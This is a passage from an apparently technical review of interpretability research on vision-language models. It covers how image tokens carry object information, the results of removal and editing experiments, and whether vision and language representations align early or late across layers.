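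The removal tests are better evidence. Fan and colleagues' model performed no worse without the sinks, and Neo and colleagues got a similar result on LLaVA-1.5 by replacing the register tokens, about three per picture, with an average token. In 5% of descriptions, the model then failed to mention an object it had previously named, and none of its yes-or-no answers about the object changed. Replacing random tokens had about the same effect.

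Neither test proves that sinks are empty, since sinks could contain a summary that the model can also assemble from other tokens. But LLaVA-1.5 can recognise objects and answer ordinary questions without the sinks, so a lens on the other tokens is unlikely to miss anything essential to those tasks.

### Whether content stays at its patch

CLIP lets every patch draw on every other patch, so the token over the sofa could contain "dog". Kravets and colleagues measured how often this kind of displacement happens in models trained with VISTA, the method that fits image tokens to a text SAE. They used 380 COCO photographs and proceeded as follows:

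1. At each layer, find the three most active SAE features in the picture and the image token where each one is strongest.
2. Have a language model keep only the features whose labels name an object that is in the picture.
3. Check whether the token lies inside COCO's bounding box for that object.

The table gives the share of tokens that did.

| Vision encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
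|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

The feature for "cat" is almost always strongest on the cat with DINOv2, but usually strongest somewhere else with CLIP and the smaller Gemma. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to the encoders' training. CLIP's training rewards a good match between the whole image and its caption, which does little to keep the "cat" feature on the cat. DINOv2's training also rewards good representations of small regions.

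That can't be the whole explanation, because the same CLIP encoder scores 0.201 with one language model and 0.642 with another. Kravets and colleagues suggest that larger language models help, but CLIP scores only 0.261 with LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is almost as large as Gemma-2-9B.

CLIP's sinks might contribute. SAE scores grow with vector length, so a few tokens with very long vectors could score highest for "cat" even if the tokens on the cat also represent it. Consistent with this, the most active features in a picture were spread over only about five different tokens across the layers with CLIP, compared with nine for DINOv2. Repeating the measurement without the longest tokens would test this. The current score shows only where a feature is strongest, not the other places where it is present.

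#### One object in one patch

Fan and colleagues shrank an object or a few letters to fit into a single patch. They made 70 such images and asked LLaVA-1.5 what the object was, what colour it was and how many there were. The model recognised six objects, and for five of them it also got the colour and number right. It could read "Jack", a four-letter word with a single vocabulary entry, but often failed on strings such as "tT" and "gb" that the vocabulary splits in two.

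They conclude that one token can carry several properties of an object at once, but six objects are limited evidence for this. The design also doesn't isolate the token, since CLIP may have copied some of the information to the surrounding patches. The colour errors suggest this happened, because the wrong answers tended to match the background.

### Removing the tokens over an object

Neo and colleagues tested where LLaVA-1.5 stores the information it uses to name an object by replacing some of its image tokens and counting how often a correct answer became wrong. They chose simple COCO photographs with a small object that appears only once. They made a copy of each photograph with the object hidden under noise, and kept the photograph only if the model named the object in the original but not in the copy. This excluded cases where the model could answer "keyboard" from the desk and screen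 alone.

The replacement was the average of the image tokens from 50,000 other pictures. A vector of zeros would have been simpler, but it is unlike anything the model normally receives, and that alone might change the answer.

They asked about the object in three ways: a request to describe the image, a yes-or-no question about the object, and 100 handwritten questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

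| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Handwritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Up to two patches away | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Most important by gradient | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

The tokens in the gradient row were chosen by a standard method for estimating which inputs matter most to an answer. Replacing those 40 tokens did less damage than replacing 33 tokens on and around the object.

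According to the paper's abstract, accuracy "drops by over 70% when object-specific tokens are removed". That figure comes from removing the ring of neighbouring tokens as well. Replacing only the tokens on the object left two thirds of the descriptions correct. Replacing 40 random tokens had little effect, so the information is local, but it extends at least one patch beyond the object's outline. If a lens returns "dog" for a patch of sofa right next to the dog, that reading may therefore be correct.

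This result also qualifies the low location scores for CLIP, which LLaVA-1.5 uses. The tokens on and around an object contain what the model needs to name it. If CLIP had scattered the information about an object across the picture, removing 6% of the tokens could not have done so much damage. The feature for an object can therefore be strongest in the wrong place while the content that the model uses stays roughly where it belongs.

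The LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no answers may come from only about 40 pictures. Neo and colleagues report 4,318 pictures after filtering, but these percentages are all multiples of 1/39, or of 1/41 for random tokens. The 71.8% would then be 28 out of 39, with a margin of about 14 points either way. The difference from random tokens is far larger than that, and a second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern with even larger drops (82.9% of descriptions after replacing the object and its neighbours).

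### How the information reaches the answer

The model has to move information from the object's tokens to the last text position, where it predicts the next word. To find out when this happens, Neo and colleagues blocked attention along particular routes over a range of layers by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does. They used their handwritten questions, with the answer already begun as "It is a". In the table, 1 means blocking had no effect.

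| Blocked route to the last position | Layers 1–10 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the object and its neighbours | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| From all other image tokens | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position draws on the rest of the picture in the early layers and on the object in the middle and late layers. Neo and colleagues compare this with how text models recall facts. These models first add information to the subject's tokens and then move the result to the end of the sentence.

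However, the direct route can't be the main one. When the direct route from the object's tokens was blocked at every layer, the model kept 67% of its performance. When Neo and colleagues replaced the same tokens, the model lost 87% of its correct answers. The rest of the information has to reach the answer indirectly. For example, the tokens for the question's words can also take in information from the object's tokens and pass it on.

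They tested one indirect route, through the bottom row of image tokens. Basu and colleagues had suggested that a VLM might collect a summary of the picture there, because those tokens can draw on all the rows above. Cutting the bottom row off from the rest of the image had no effect at any depth.

These results explain why the choice of layer matters when testing a description. If the information about a dog has already moved to the text tokens, changing the dog's image tokens in later layers will have little effect, even if the description was accurate.

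### Editing what a token represents

Removing a token destroys everything in it. An edit can be more specific: if a lens finds "cat" in a token, one can take away the cat and leave the rest. Kravets and colleagues did this with the directions of their text SAE features. For an image token $\mathbf{v}$ on the object, the two operations are

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \beta\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{cat}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{dog}},$$

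where $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction of a feature and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the edit, which was 10 in both cases. They applied the edits only to tokens inside the object's bounding box, in the first two or three layers.

In one picture, the model had described a cat on a couch with a pillow. After the researchers added "dog", it described a dog on a couch with a pillow, which suggests that the edit affected only the animal.

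A larger test used 100 COCO photographs, with a language model as judge. The judge scored an edit 0 if it failed, 1 if it worked but the new description contained invented details, and 2 if it worked without invented details. The average scores below are for Gemma-2-2B, with and without VISTA's extra training loss.

| Vision encoder | Removal, without | Removal, with | Replacement, without | Replacement, with |
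|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2 and the extra loss, 96 of 100 removals and 87 of 100 replacements worked, which is good evidence that these models use the text features in their image tokens. The same edits mostly failed with CLIP, which shows that a feature's location also matters.

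The average makes the removals look cleaner than they were. In 49 of the 100 cases, the model replaced the removed object with something that wasn't in the image. With the cat removed, it described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf on the couch. With the bird removed, it described a fish hanging from the branch. Subtracting a feature apparently leaves a token that still represents something, but not the original object.

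Replacement has a different weakness as a test of use. If someone adds a strong "dog" direction to a token and the model outputs "dog", the model can respond to that direction, but it may not rely on it when processing an image of a dog. Removal comes closer to testing that reliance because it changes something already present in the token.

#### Why the edits fail in ordinary models

Without the extra loss, 97 of 100 replacements failed with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, and 99 of 100 with LLaMA-3.1-8B. Kravets and colleagues take this as evidence that editing image tokens with text features works only if the tokens fit the text SAE. If so, the labels a text SAE gives to image tokens in an ordinary VLM may have little to do with what the model uses.

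But the edits had the same strength in both kinds of model, and the tokens may have differed in length. Suppose a feature direction has length 1 and is at a right angle to the token. An edit of strength 10 then turns a token of length 40 by 14 degrees and a token of length 5 by 63 degrees. If VISTA changed the tokens' length, some of the failures could be due to edits of the wrong strength. Repeating the test with a strength proportional to each token's length would separate the two explanations.

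#### Edits against invented objects

The same idea could make VLMs more accurate. According to Neo and colleagues, parallel work by Jiang and colleagues (*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*) reached similar findings with the logit lens and used them to reduce hallucinations, where a model describes objects that are not in the picture. Saini and colleagues' correction to image tokens also reduced hallucinations.

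Such results show that the edited directions affect what the model writes. They are less direct evidence for a particular description, because an edit can reduce invented objects in several ways. For instance, it might make the model less likely to mention objects of any kind. LLaVA mentioned slightly fewer real objects after Saini and colleagues' correction, which hints at this.

### When readable information goes unused

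Veikherman and colleagues studied how often a model's image tokens contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, such as saying that a red traffic light is green. They used questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, and read the image tokens with the rank-based version of the logit lens described earlier.

For each wrong answer, the researchers checked whether a trained classifier could detect both the object and its correct property in the hidden states. If it could, they counted the error as a failure to use the information. By this count, such failures made up 84.4% of the errors for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

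LLaVA answered about 39% of the questions wrongly. Combined with the 84.4%, this means that for roughly a third of all questions, a lens could find the right answer in the image tokens but the model gave a different one.

#### How firm the estimate is

The classifier can make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors where the information was present, and let $q$ be the chance that the classifier finds nothing when there is nothing to find. The classifier comes up empty in at least $q(1 - \mu)$ of all errors, so

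$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{nothing found})}{q}.$$

Nobody can measure $q$ directly, because nobody knows which pictures lack the information. As a stand-in, they added noise to the object and measured how often the classifier found nothing then. For LLaVA, it found nothing in 15.6% of the original errors, and the published bound implies about 69% for the noisy versions:

$$1 - \frac{0.156}{0.69} \approx 0.77.$$

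The same calculation gives 61.0% for Qwen.

The bound holds only if the classifier is at least as likely to find nothing in a picture that truly lacks the information as in a noisy one, and this may not be the case. Suppose the tokens over a fire engine represent "fire engine" but not its colour. "Red" might still rank above the other colours because the two words are associated, and the classifier would then report a colour that the model never encoded. Noise hides the fire engine as well as its colour, so testing on noisy pictures would not reveal this mistake. If the true $q$ were 40% instead of 69%, the lower bound for LLaVA would fall to 61%, and at 20% to 22%.

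Guessing from the object is less likely to give the right answer when the object is unusual, such as a yellow fire engine. If most of the model's errors involve such objects, guessing may be only a small problem. Some answers counted as errors may also be defensible. If a table is made of both wood and glass, a model that answers "wood" has not necessarily ignored the glass.

#### Making the model look

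To test their diagnosis, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from every text token to the image tokens inside the object's bounding box. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier had found the information, and 12% of the other errors. One would expect this difference if the information was more often present in the first group.

Three quarters of the supposedly correctable errors remained, though, even with a human annotation telling the model where to look. The models seem to find the traffic light but still get its colour wrong, so looking in the wrong place was probably not the main problem. A classifier that used only the attention from the object's name could distinguish the object's region from the rest of the image almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen, where guessing gives 0.5.

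The problem may also start before the language model. Fu and colleagues, cited by Veikherman and colleagues, found that information that is easy to recover from the middle of the vision encoder can fail to influence a VLM's answer. In Du and colleagues' recolouring experiments on Qwen3-VL, the researchers know exactly which features the model ignored because they added those features themselves.

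### Whether LatentLens descriptions are faithful

Interpretability researchers call a description faithful if it names what the model uses. None of the tests above covered the words and phrases that LatentLens returns, and Krojer and colleagues leave experiments on their faithfulness for future work.

Krojer and colleagues make a stronger claim in their lay summary on the ICML site than in the paper. They write that they had hypothesised that a language model can only make sense of images by "translating" them into meaningful words, and that "our hypothesis proved correct". The study supports the weaker claim that most image tokens lie near text vectors with a related meaning. It doesn't show that the model needs this resemblance, because the researchers never removed it.

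There is a good argument that an image token's resemblance to a text vector should matter, because the layers apply the same weights to image and text tokens. If an image token is close enough to the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", the next layer has to treat the two almost alike, and later text tokens can get "clocks" from either. If this argument is right, faithfulness follows from the architecture and needs no separate proof.

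The argument depends on what counts as close enough. Among the matches that Krojer and colleagues published, cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.5 are typical. Take an image token of length 10 with a similarity of 0.4 to its best match. The part that points along the text vector has length 4, and the part at a right angle to it has length

$$\sqrt{10^2 - 4^2} \approx 9.2.$$

The match accounts for 16% of the squared length, and the description doesn't cover the other 84%. The model might use mostly the described part, because its layers learned to respond to text, or mostly the rest, which could contain the object's position, its exact shade or anything else that text rarely expresses.

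VLMs with DINOv2 produce weaker captions than those with CLIP, even though their image tokens are about as interpretable. This gives some reason to doubt that the descriptions of the tokens cover what matters most.

### An experiment that would decide it

Krojer and colleagues suggest comparing how interpretable and uninterpretable tokens affect the model's performance. One could remove equal numbers of each and see which removal lowers performance more. This would be useful, but interpretable tokens may lie on objects more often, and removing tokens on objects lowers performance whether or not their descriptions are faithful. A better experiment would change only the part of each token that its description refers to.

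OLMo with CLIP would be a suitable model, because its language model stayed frozen and LatentLens has already produced results for it. The pictures and questions could follow Neo and colleagues, with a small object that the model names correctly only when it is visible. For each image token $\mathbf{h}$ on the object or next to it:

1. Find the five text vectors that LatentLens matches to the token.
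2. Compute a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions, and write them as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$.
3. Replace the token's values along these directions with those of the average image token $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top(\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}).$$

The edit has to include the neighbours because of the redundancy that both Fan and colleagues and Neo and colleagues found. Editing a single token would probably change nothing, and the result would look like evidence against LatentLens.

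Four versions of the edit would distinguish between the possible outcomes. In the third, $\mathbf{Q}$ covers the matches of both a dog token and a cat token, and the edit replaces the dog token's values along those directions with the cat token's.

| Edit to the tokens of a dog | If the descriptions are faithful | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Average out the described part | The model stops naming the dog | Little change |
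| Average out the directions of unrelated words, with a change of the same size | Little change | About the same effect as the first edit |
| Exchange the described part with that of a cat | The model says "cat" | It still says "dog" |
| Keep the described part and average out the rest | It still says "dog" | It stops naming the dog |

The second row is the essential control. Any large enough change to a token can disturb the model, so the first edit is evidence only if it does more damage than a random edit of equal size. Each edit should also be followed by a question about another object in the picture, such as the sofa. If the model stops naming that object as well, the edit was too crude to isolate the object it targeted.

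The model may well stop naming the dog after the first edit and also after the fourth, which would mean that it needs both parts. The size of each effect, compared with that of completely replacing the same tokens, would then matter most. With 1,000 pictures, the margin of error on the difference between two edits would be about 4 percentage points.

The edits should be made at the input and in the first few layers, before much image information has reached the text tokens. At layer 24, even a perfectly faithful description might make no difference to the answer. For models with hubs, such as Qwen2-VL, the matches would have to come from the z-scored search, because otherwise $\mathbf{Q}$ would contain the same few directions for almost every token.

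## What the findings say about how vision and language representations align

Whether image tokens align with language early or late depends partly on what "aligned" means. The word has at least four meanings in this literature:

- The text vectors nearest to an image token have a related meaning. LatentLens measures this.
- Image vectors and text vectors occupy the same region of the space.
- A simple map, such as a single matrix, turns image vectors into vectors that the language model can use.
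- Relations among concepts match, so things whose image vectors are close together also have text vectors that are close together.

An image token can have the right nearest word even if image and text vectors occupy separate regions. In this invented example, the third number in each vector only marks whether that vector came from an image. The table gives cosine similarities.

| | "zebra" (1, 0, 0) | "bus" (0, 1, 0) | The other image token |
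|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra patch (1, 0, 5) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Bus patch (0, 1, 5) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

A lens would label both patches correctly, even though they are far closer to each other than to any word. LatentLens cannot detect this separation between patches and words because it searches only text vectors. A simple map also turns each patch into its word by deleting the third number.

Images can relate to each other as their words do without lying near those words. Rotating every image vector in the same way would preserve the distances between images, but the word nearest to the zebra image might become "bus". A simple map from image vectors to word vectors can also exist where these relations differ. If image vectors varied mostly by colour, a white horse might lie closer to a white bus than to a brown horse. A matrix that shrinks the colour direction would correct this.

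Researchers call a separation between the image and text regions a modality gap. CLIP has one, although its training rewards matching images with captions. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) notes that closing the gap does not always improve results. *TowerBridge* (2026) improved matching without mixing the two regions. Its edits to 21 CLIP models increased the lead of the right image or caption over the best wrong one, but an image's ten nearest neighbours still rarely included text, and the distance between an image and its own caption often grew.

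### The Mid-Layer Leap

LatentLens also records the layer that each matching text vector came from. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input mostly resemble text from the middle layers, typically 8 to 16, rather than the first layers, as one might expect. They called this the Mid-Layer Leap.

| Model | Text that input image tokens match | Text that later image tokens match |
|---|---|---|
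| OLMo-7B with SigLIP | Mostly layer 8 | The same layer as the image token, from about layer 8 on |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | Layer 16 | Still layer 16 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Layer 4 | The same layer as the image token, from layer 1 on |

All six released VLMs showed a leap at the input. The layer numbers are approximate because the index has text vectors from only some layers, with none between layers 8 and 16, for example.

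Krojer and colleagues explain this by saying that the vision encoder has already combined information from across the picture, so an image token arrives in a state that a word reaches only after several layers of context. They also point out that image tokens in the frozen models change little with depth. That helps explain why image tokens in Qwen2 with SigLIP keep matching layer 16, but not why they matched it to begin with, since a vector that never changed could just as well have matched layer 1 throughout.

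#### Could hubs or vector length produce it?

Vector length cannot produce the leap directly, because cosine similarity ignores it. A few extreme dimensions could still dominate the comparison. Krojer and colleagues checked the longest image token in each of the nine models they trained, and found that its values followed a bell curve across all dimensions. If the values have a standard deviation of $s$ around zero, a token with 4,096 dimensions has a length of about $64s$. Its cosine similarity with a text vector dominated by one dimension would typically be about

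$$\frac{s}{64s} \approx 0.016.$$

The similarities at layer 16 were mostly much higher. With CLIP and either LLaMA3 or Qwen2, they clustered around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. Extreme dimensions are therefore unlikely to be the cause, although the check covered only one token per model.

A direction that all image tokens share is harder to rule out. Suppose that in the earlier example the words' vectors stay the same at layer 1 but gain a third number by layer 8, so that "zebra" becomes (1, 0, 0.5) and "bus" becomes (0, 1, 0.5). These are the similarities to the zebra patch:

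| | "zebra", layer 1 | "zebra", layer 8 | "bus", layer 1 | "bus", layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.44 |
| After subtracting each side's average | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

With the original vectors, the patch most closely matches the right word at layer 8. The closest match is at that layer only because its text vectors contain some of the direction that all image tokens share. After subtracting the averages, the patch still matches the right word, but the match no longer leaps to layer 8.

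Good descriptions therefore don't prove that the leap reflects meaning. Z-scoring, the correction for hubs that Krojer and colleagues introduced in November 2026, would be a good way to test this because it subtracts these averages. Their update applies it to the interpretability scores but does not repeat the layer counts. Until someone repeats those counts with z-scoring, the leap is well supported in raw cosine similarity, but its cause is uncertain, especially for the three released models with known hubs.

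### Skipping the early layers

If image tokens arrive in a form suited to the middle layers, the early layers should contribute little to processing them. Fan and colleagues tested this by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B so that image tokens entered at a later layer. In two other versions, image tokens passed through every layer but received no updates from attention or from the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately. The scores are averages over benchmarks.

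| Version | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Avoiding false claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Entry at layer 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| Entry at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
| Entry at layer 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 52.9 |
| Entry at layer 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| Entry at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |
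| No attention updates | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| No feed-forward updates | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |

LLaVA can do without the first few layers of image processing, and even locates objects slightly better that way. But removing attention updates from every layer lowered its score for locating objects by almost 17 points. The language model's processing of image tokens is therefore useful, mainly for questions that depend on where things are.

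These models were retrained, so they show that a projector can learn to supply input for a middle layer, not that an ordinary projector already does. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* tested models that were already trained. The researchers copied the image tokens past a range of layers and hid them from the text in those layers. Skipping the first six layers preserved more than 90% of the benefit of having the image in LLaVA-7B, OneVision-4B and InternVL2-8B. When they skipped a few early layers for text, performance on language tasks fell almost to chance.

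The paper links this result to the Mid-Layer Leap. The result shows that later layers can use image tokens much as the projector outputs them, but it doesn't establish that the tokens' resemblance to middle-layer text is the reason. If the early layers barely change an image token, skipping them will make little difference whatever the token resembles.

Fan and colleagues also tested vector length by shrinking LLaVA's image tokens to a hundredth of their length at the input. The tokens then changed with depth much as text tokens do, but the model understood images less well. They conclude that the projector "deliberately amplifies" its output to get past the early layers. However, LLaVA had learned to work with long image tokens, so shrinking them this much could hurt performance for other reasons. Li and colleagues improved the same model by matching the lengths of image and text tokens,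 which suggests that image tokens don't need to be so long.

### Making pictures from words

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, approached the question from the other direction. They started with a word and searched for a picture that produces a similar hidden state. For "Jupiter" at a given layer of Gemma 3 4B, the procedure is:

1. Take the word's hidden state and subtract the average for 100 assorted words.
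2. Start with a grey picture. Subtract the average image token of a plain grey picture from each of its tokens and take a weighted average of the results.
3. Adjust the pixels over 600 steps to increase the cosine similarity between the two vectors.
4. Ask GPT-5 what the picture shows.

An unrestricted search could find meaningless noise that happens to produce the right vector. To prevent this, Wybitul and colleagues built each picture from coarse and fine layers of detail and shifted it randomly during the search. Using a separate model as the judge also helps, because GPT-5 is unlikely to recognize Jupiter in noise that produces the right vector only because of a quirk in Gemma.

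At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised over half of the pictures made for animals and for activities, over 70% of those for seasons, and over 30% of those for celebrations. For all these rates, it was given a hint about the category, such as "What animal is in the image?" Without hints, it reliably recognised only animals. The figure for seasons is the weakest evidence, because it covers just four concepts and a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

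The animal result is still good evidence of early alignment. The search used no examples of what a zebra looks like, so the information had to come from the word's hidden state and from how Gemma processes images. But the result doesn't show whether image and text tokens occupy the same region, because the procedure subtracts an average from each. It is also compatible with the Mid-Layer Leap, because an image token can match a word at layer 1 and match it better at layer 8.

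A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable picture exists, because the search may have got stuck on a poor one, or the restrictions that prevent noise may have excluded a good one. Wybitul and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound. Recognition collapsed in the middle layers, where other studies find strong alignment. Images and words may match less well there, or the right picture may just be harder to find.

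### The case for late alignment

Other studies provide good evidence that the alignment changes in later layers. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM on Qwen2.5-0.5B, updating the vision encoder and the language model as well as the projector. They then projected each layer's hidden states onto the three directions of greatest variation. In the middle layers, image and text tokens formed separate narrow cones, which had merged by the final layers.

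This evidence concerns the regions that image and text tokens occupy. Two sets of vectors can overlap along three directions and remain apart along hundreds of others, so a stronger test would measure how often image tokens have text neighbours and vice versa. The merging also doesn't show that early image tokens are meaningless. Suharitdamrong and colleagues describe them as "lacking linguistic structure", but did not look for their nearest words.

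*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* found the strongest alignment in the middle layers, but measured the last token of the prompt, not image tokens. The researchers asked each question twice, once with a picture and once with a caption in its place. For every question they found its nearest neighbour $j$ among the picture versions, and then looked up how close the same neighbour ranked among the caption versions. If $r_i$ is that rank for question $i$ and there are $N$ questions, the information imbalance is

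$$\Delta = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_i r_i.$$

With 3,000 questions, unrelated hidden states would give an average rank of about 1,500 and an imbalance of 1, while well-aligned ones give an imbalance close to 0. After instruction tuning, the imbalance was lowest around layers 6 to 13 in LLaVA-7B, 8 to 13 in InternVL2-8B and 16 to 22 in OneVision-4B. These are roughly the depths at which the last token's hidden state contains the necessary information from the picture.

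Those layers also matter for training. Tuning only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA's language model gave 98.9% of the performance of tuning every layer, while tuning only the other layers gave 93.7%. The middle layers are therefore important even though image tokens align early, because they combine the picture with the question, and instruction tuning improves that step.

The pattern in PaliGemma is similar. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, replaced hidden states in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4. Replacing them for text tokens changed the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 34.23, compared with only 0.20 for image tokens. Either the image tokens had barely changed between those layers, or the text tokens no longer depended on them by layer 15.

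Shanbhag and colleagues favour the first explanation because they found that attention to the image rose near the end. Their attention figures are hard to accept, though, because their reported peak average of 0.0013 per image token adds up to 1.33 across 1,024 image tokens, and attention weights can only add up to 1. Averaging per token also makes attention to the image look smaller than it is, since even 0.0005 per image token would give the image about half of the total.

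### Which disagreements are real

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each study compared.

| Study | Comparison | Where alignment appears |
|---|---|---|
| Krojer and colleagues | Single image tokens with their nearest text vectors | From the input |
| Wybitul and colleagues | A picture and a word, after subtracting averages | From layer 1 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Image tokens with copies built from text features | Around layer 18 of 26 |
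| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | The regions that image and text tokens occupy | Final layers |
| *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* | The last prompt token after a picture and after a caption | Middle layers |

The findings of early alignment with LatentLens and late alignment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can both be right. LatentLens can identify the correct word even if the nearest text vector accounts for only a small part of the image token. An SAE's reconstruction error also includes whatever the text features miss, so it can stay high even when the nearest word is correct.

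Other differences seem to come from the models themselves. For example, image tokens change far more with depth in Qwen2-VL than in the frozen models. So there is probably no single depth at which vision and language align in all VLMs.

The middle layers are harder to interpret. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* finds that pictures and captions are most alike there, but Wybitul and colleagues' pictures become unrecognisable in the middle layers. The two studies used different models and different tokens. Applying both methods to Gemma 3 would show whether the findings still conflict.

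### Why vision is so easy to add

A language model that learned only from text can describe pictures after someone trains a small projector to connect it to a vision model. One popular explanation is that vision and language models represent the world in similar ways even before anyone connects them. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

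Their main evidence used 1,024 images with captions. For each pair $i$, they found the $k$ nearest images according to a vision model, $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$, and the $k$ nearest captions according to a language model, $N_k^{\text{txt}}(i)$. The score is the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{img}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{txt}}(i)|}{k}.$$

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, then searched a much larger collection.

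| Number of pairs searched | Overlap with 10 neighbours | Overlap with 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In the small collection, an average of 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 by chance. In the large one, fewer than one in a hundred matched. With so many candidates, the models may pick different but reasonable neighbours, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

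The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues scaled the number of neighbours with the collection, to 1% of its size. They conclude that the models' representations share broad categories but organise the details differently. Two vision models, or two language models, still aligned with each other in the large collection, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

#### What the models have in common

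Large models can also get high similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared content. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly mismatched pairs. Across 204 combinations of vision and language models, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

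You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the important distinction is between relations and distances. They connected all the samples with the shortest possible network of links and counted how many links the image and text versions shared. This global measure also rose with model size. The trend weakened when they required the lengths of the shared links to agree. If $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the scaled lengths of a link in the two models, it counts for

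$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

The requirement quickly becomes stricter as $\tau$ falls. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at $\tau = 1$ but only 0.00007 at $\tau = 0.01$, a setting You and colleagues call moderate. Unsurprisingly, little alignment remains at the stricter settings. The result still shows that two models can represent the same things as related but differ in how closely they relate them.

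Another objection is philosophical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that relying on such scores risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation, and that researchers should study how a system uses its representations. A VLM offers one way to do this, because its language model has to use the image tokens to write a caption.

All these comparisons are between whole pictures and captions, so they don't directly explain what individual image tokens contain. But agreement on broad categories would fit the finding that DINOv2's image tokens are about as readable as CLIP's, even though its captions are worse.

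#### What the projector learns

A projector can shrink some directions and stretch others, so it can work even if the encoder and the language model differ in which pictures they represent as most similar. Merullo and colleagues' success with a single linear layer is therefore weaker evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis than it may seem.

Training could also teach the projector many details that the two models did not already share. A matrix that converts 1,024 numbers into 4,096 has about 4.2 million adjustable values, and the captions Krojer and colleagues used for training contained about 16 million words. But training the projector cannot make up for an encoder without useful structure, as Merullo and colleagues showed with a randomly weighted encoder.

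Caption training may explain the Mid-Layer Leap. It adjusts the projector only to help later text positions predict the caption. If those positions draw on the image mainly in the middle layers, and image tokens with large norms barely change before then, the projector has to supply at the input what those positions will use several layers later. Producing vectors that resemble middle-layer text representations would be a natural way to do this. Training a projector with a limit on vector norm would test this explanation. If it is right, the image tokens should change more in the early layers and, at the input, resemble text representations from earlier layers.

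The most plausible account combines these explanations. The encoder separates things that people name differently, the language model groups many of them in a similar way, and caption training fits a map between the two representations, which need not have converged completely.

### The possible cost of word-like tokens

Image tokens' resemblance to words could make it harder for a model to see things it has no word for. Su and Kreshuk (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight MLLMs Cannot Compare What They Cannot Name*, using synthetic drawings of ants. Each question showed two ants and asked which had the longer legs, bristles, antennae or mandibles (jaws), or whether they were about equal. The differences were deliberately large. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 33%.

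| Model | Legs | Bristles | Antennae | Mandibles |
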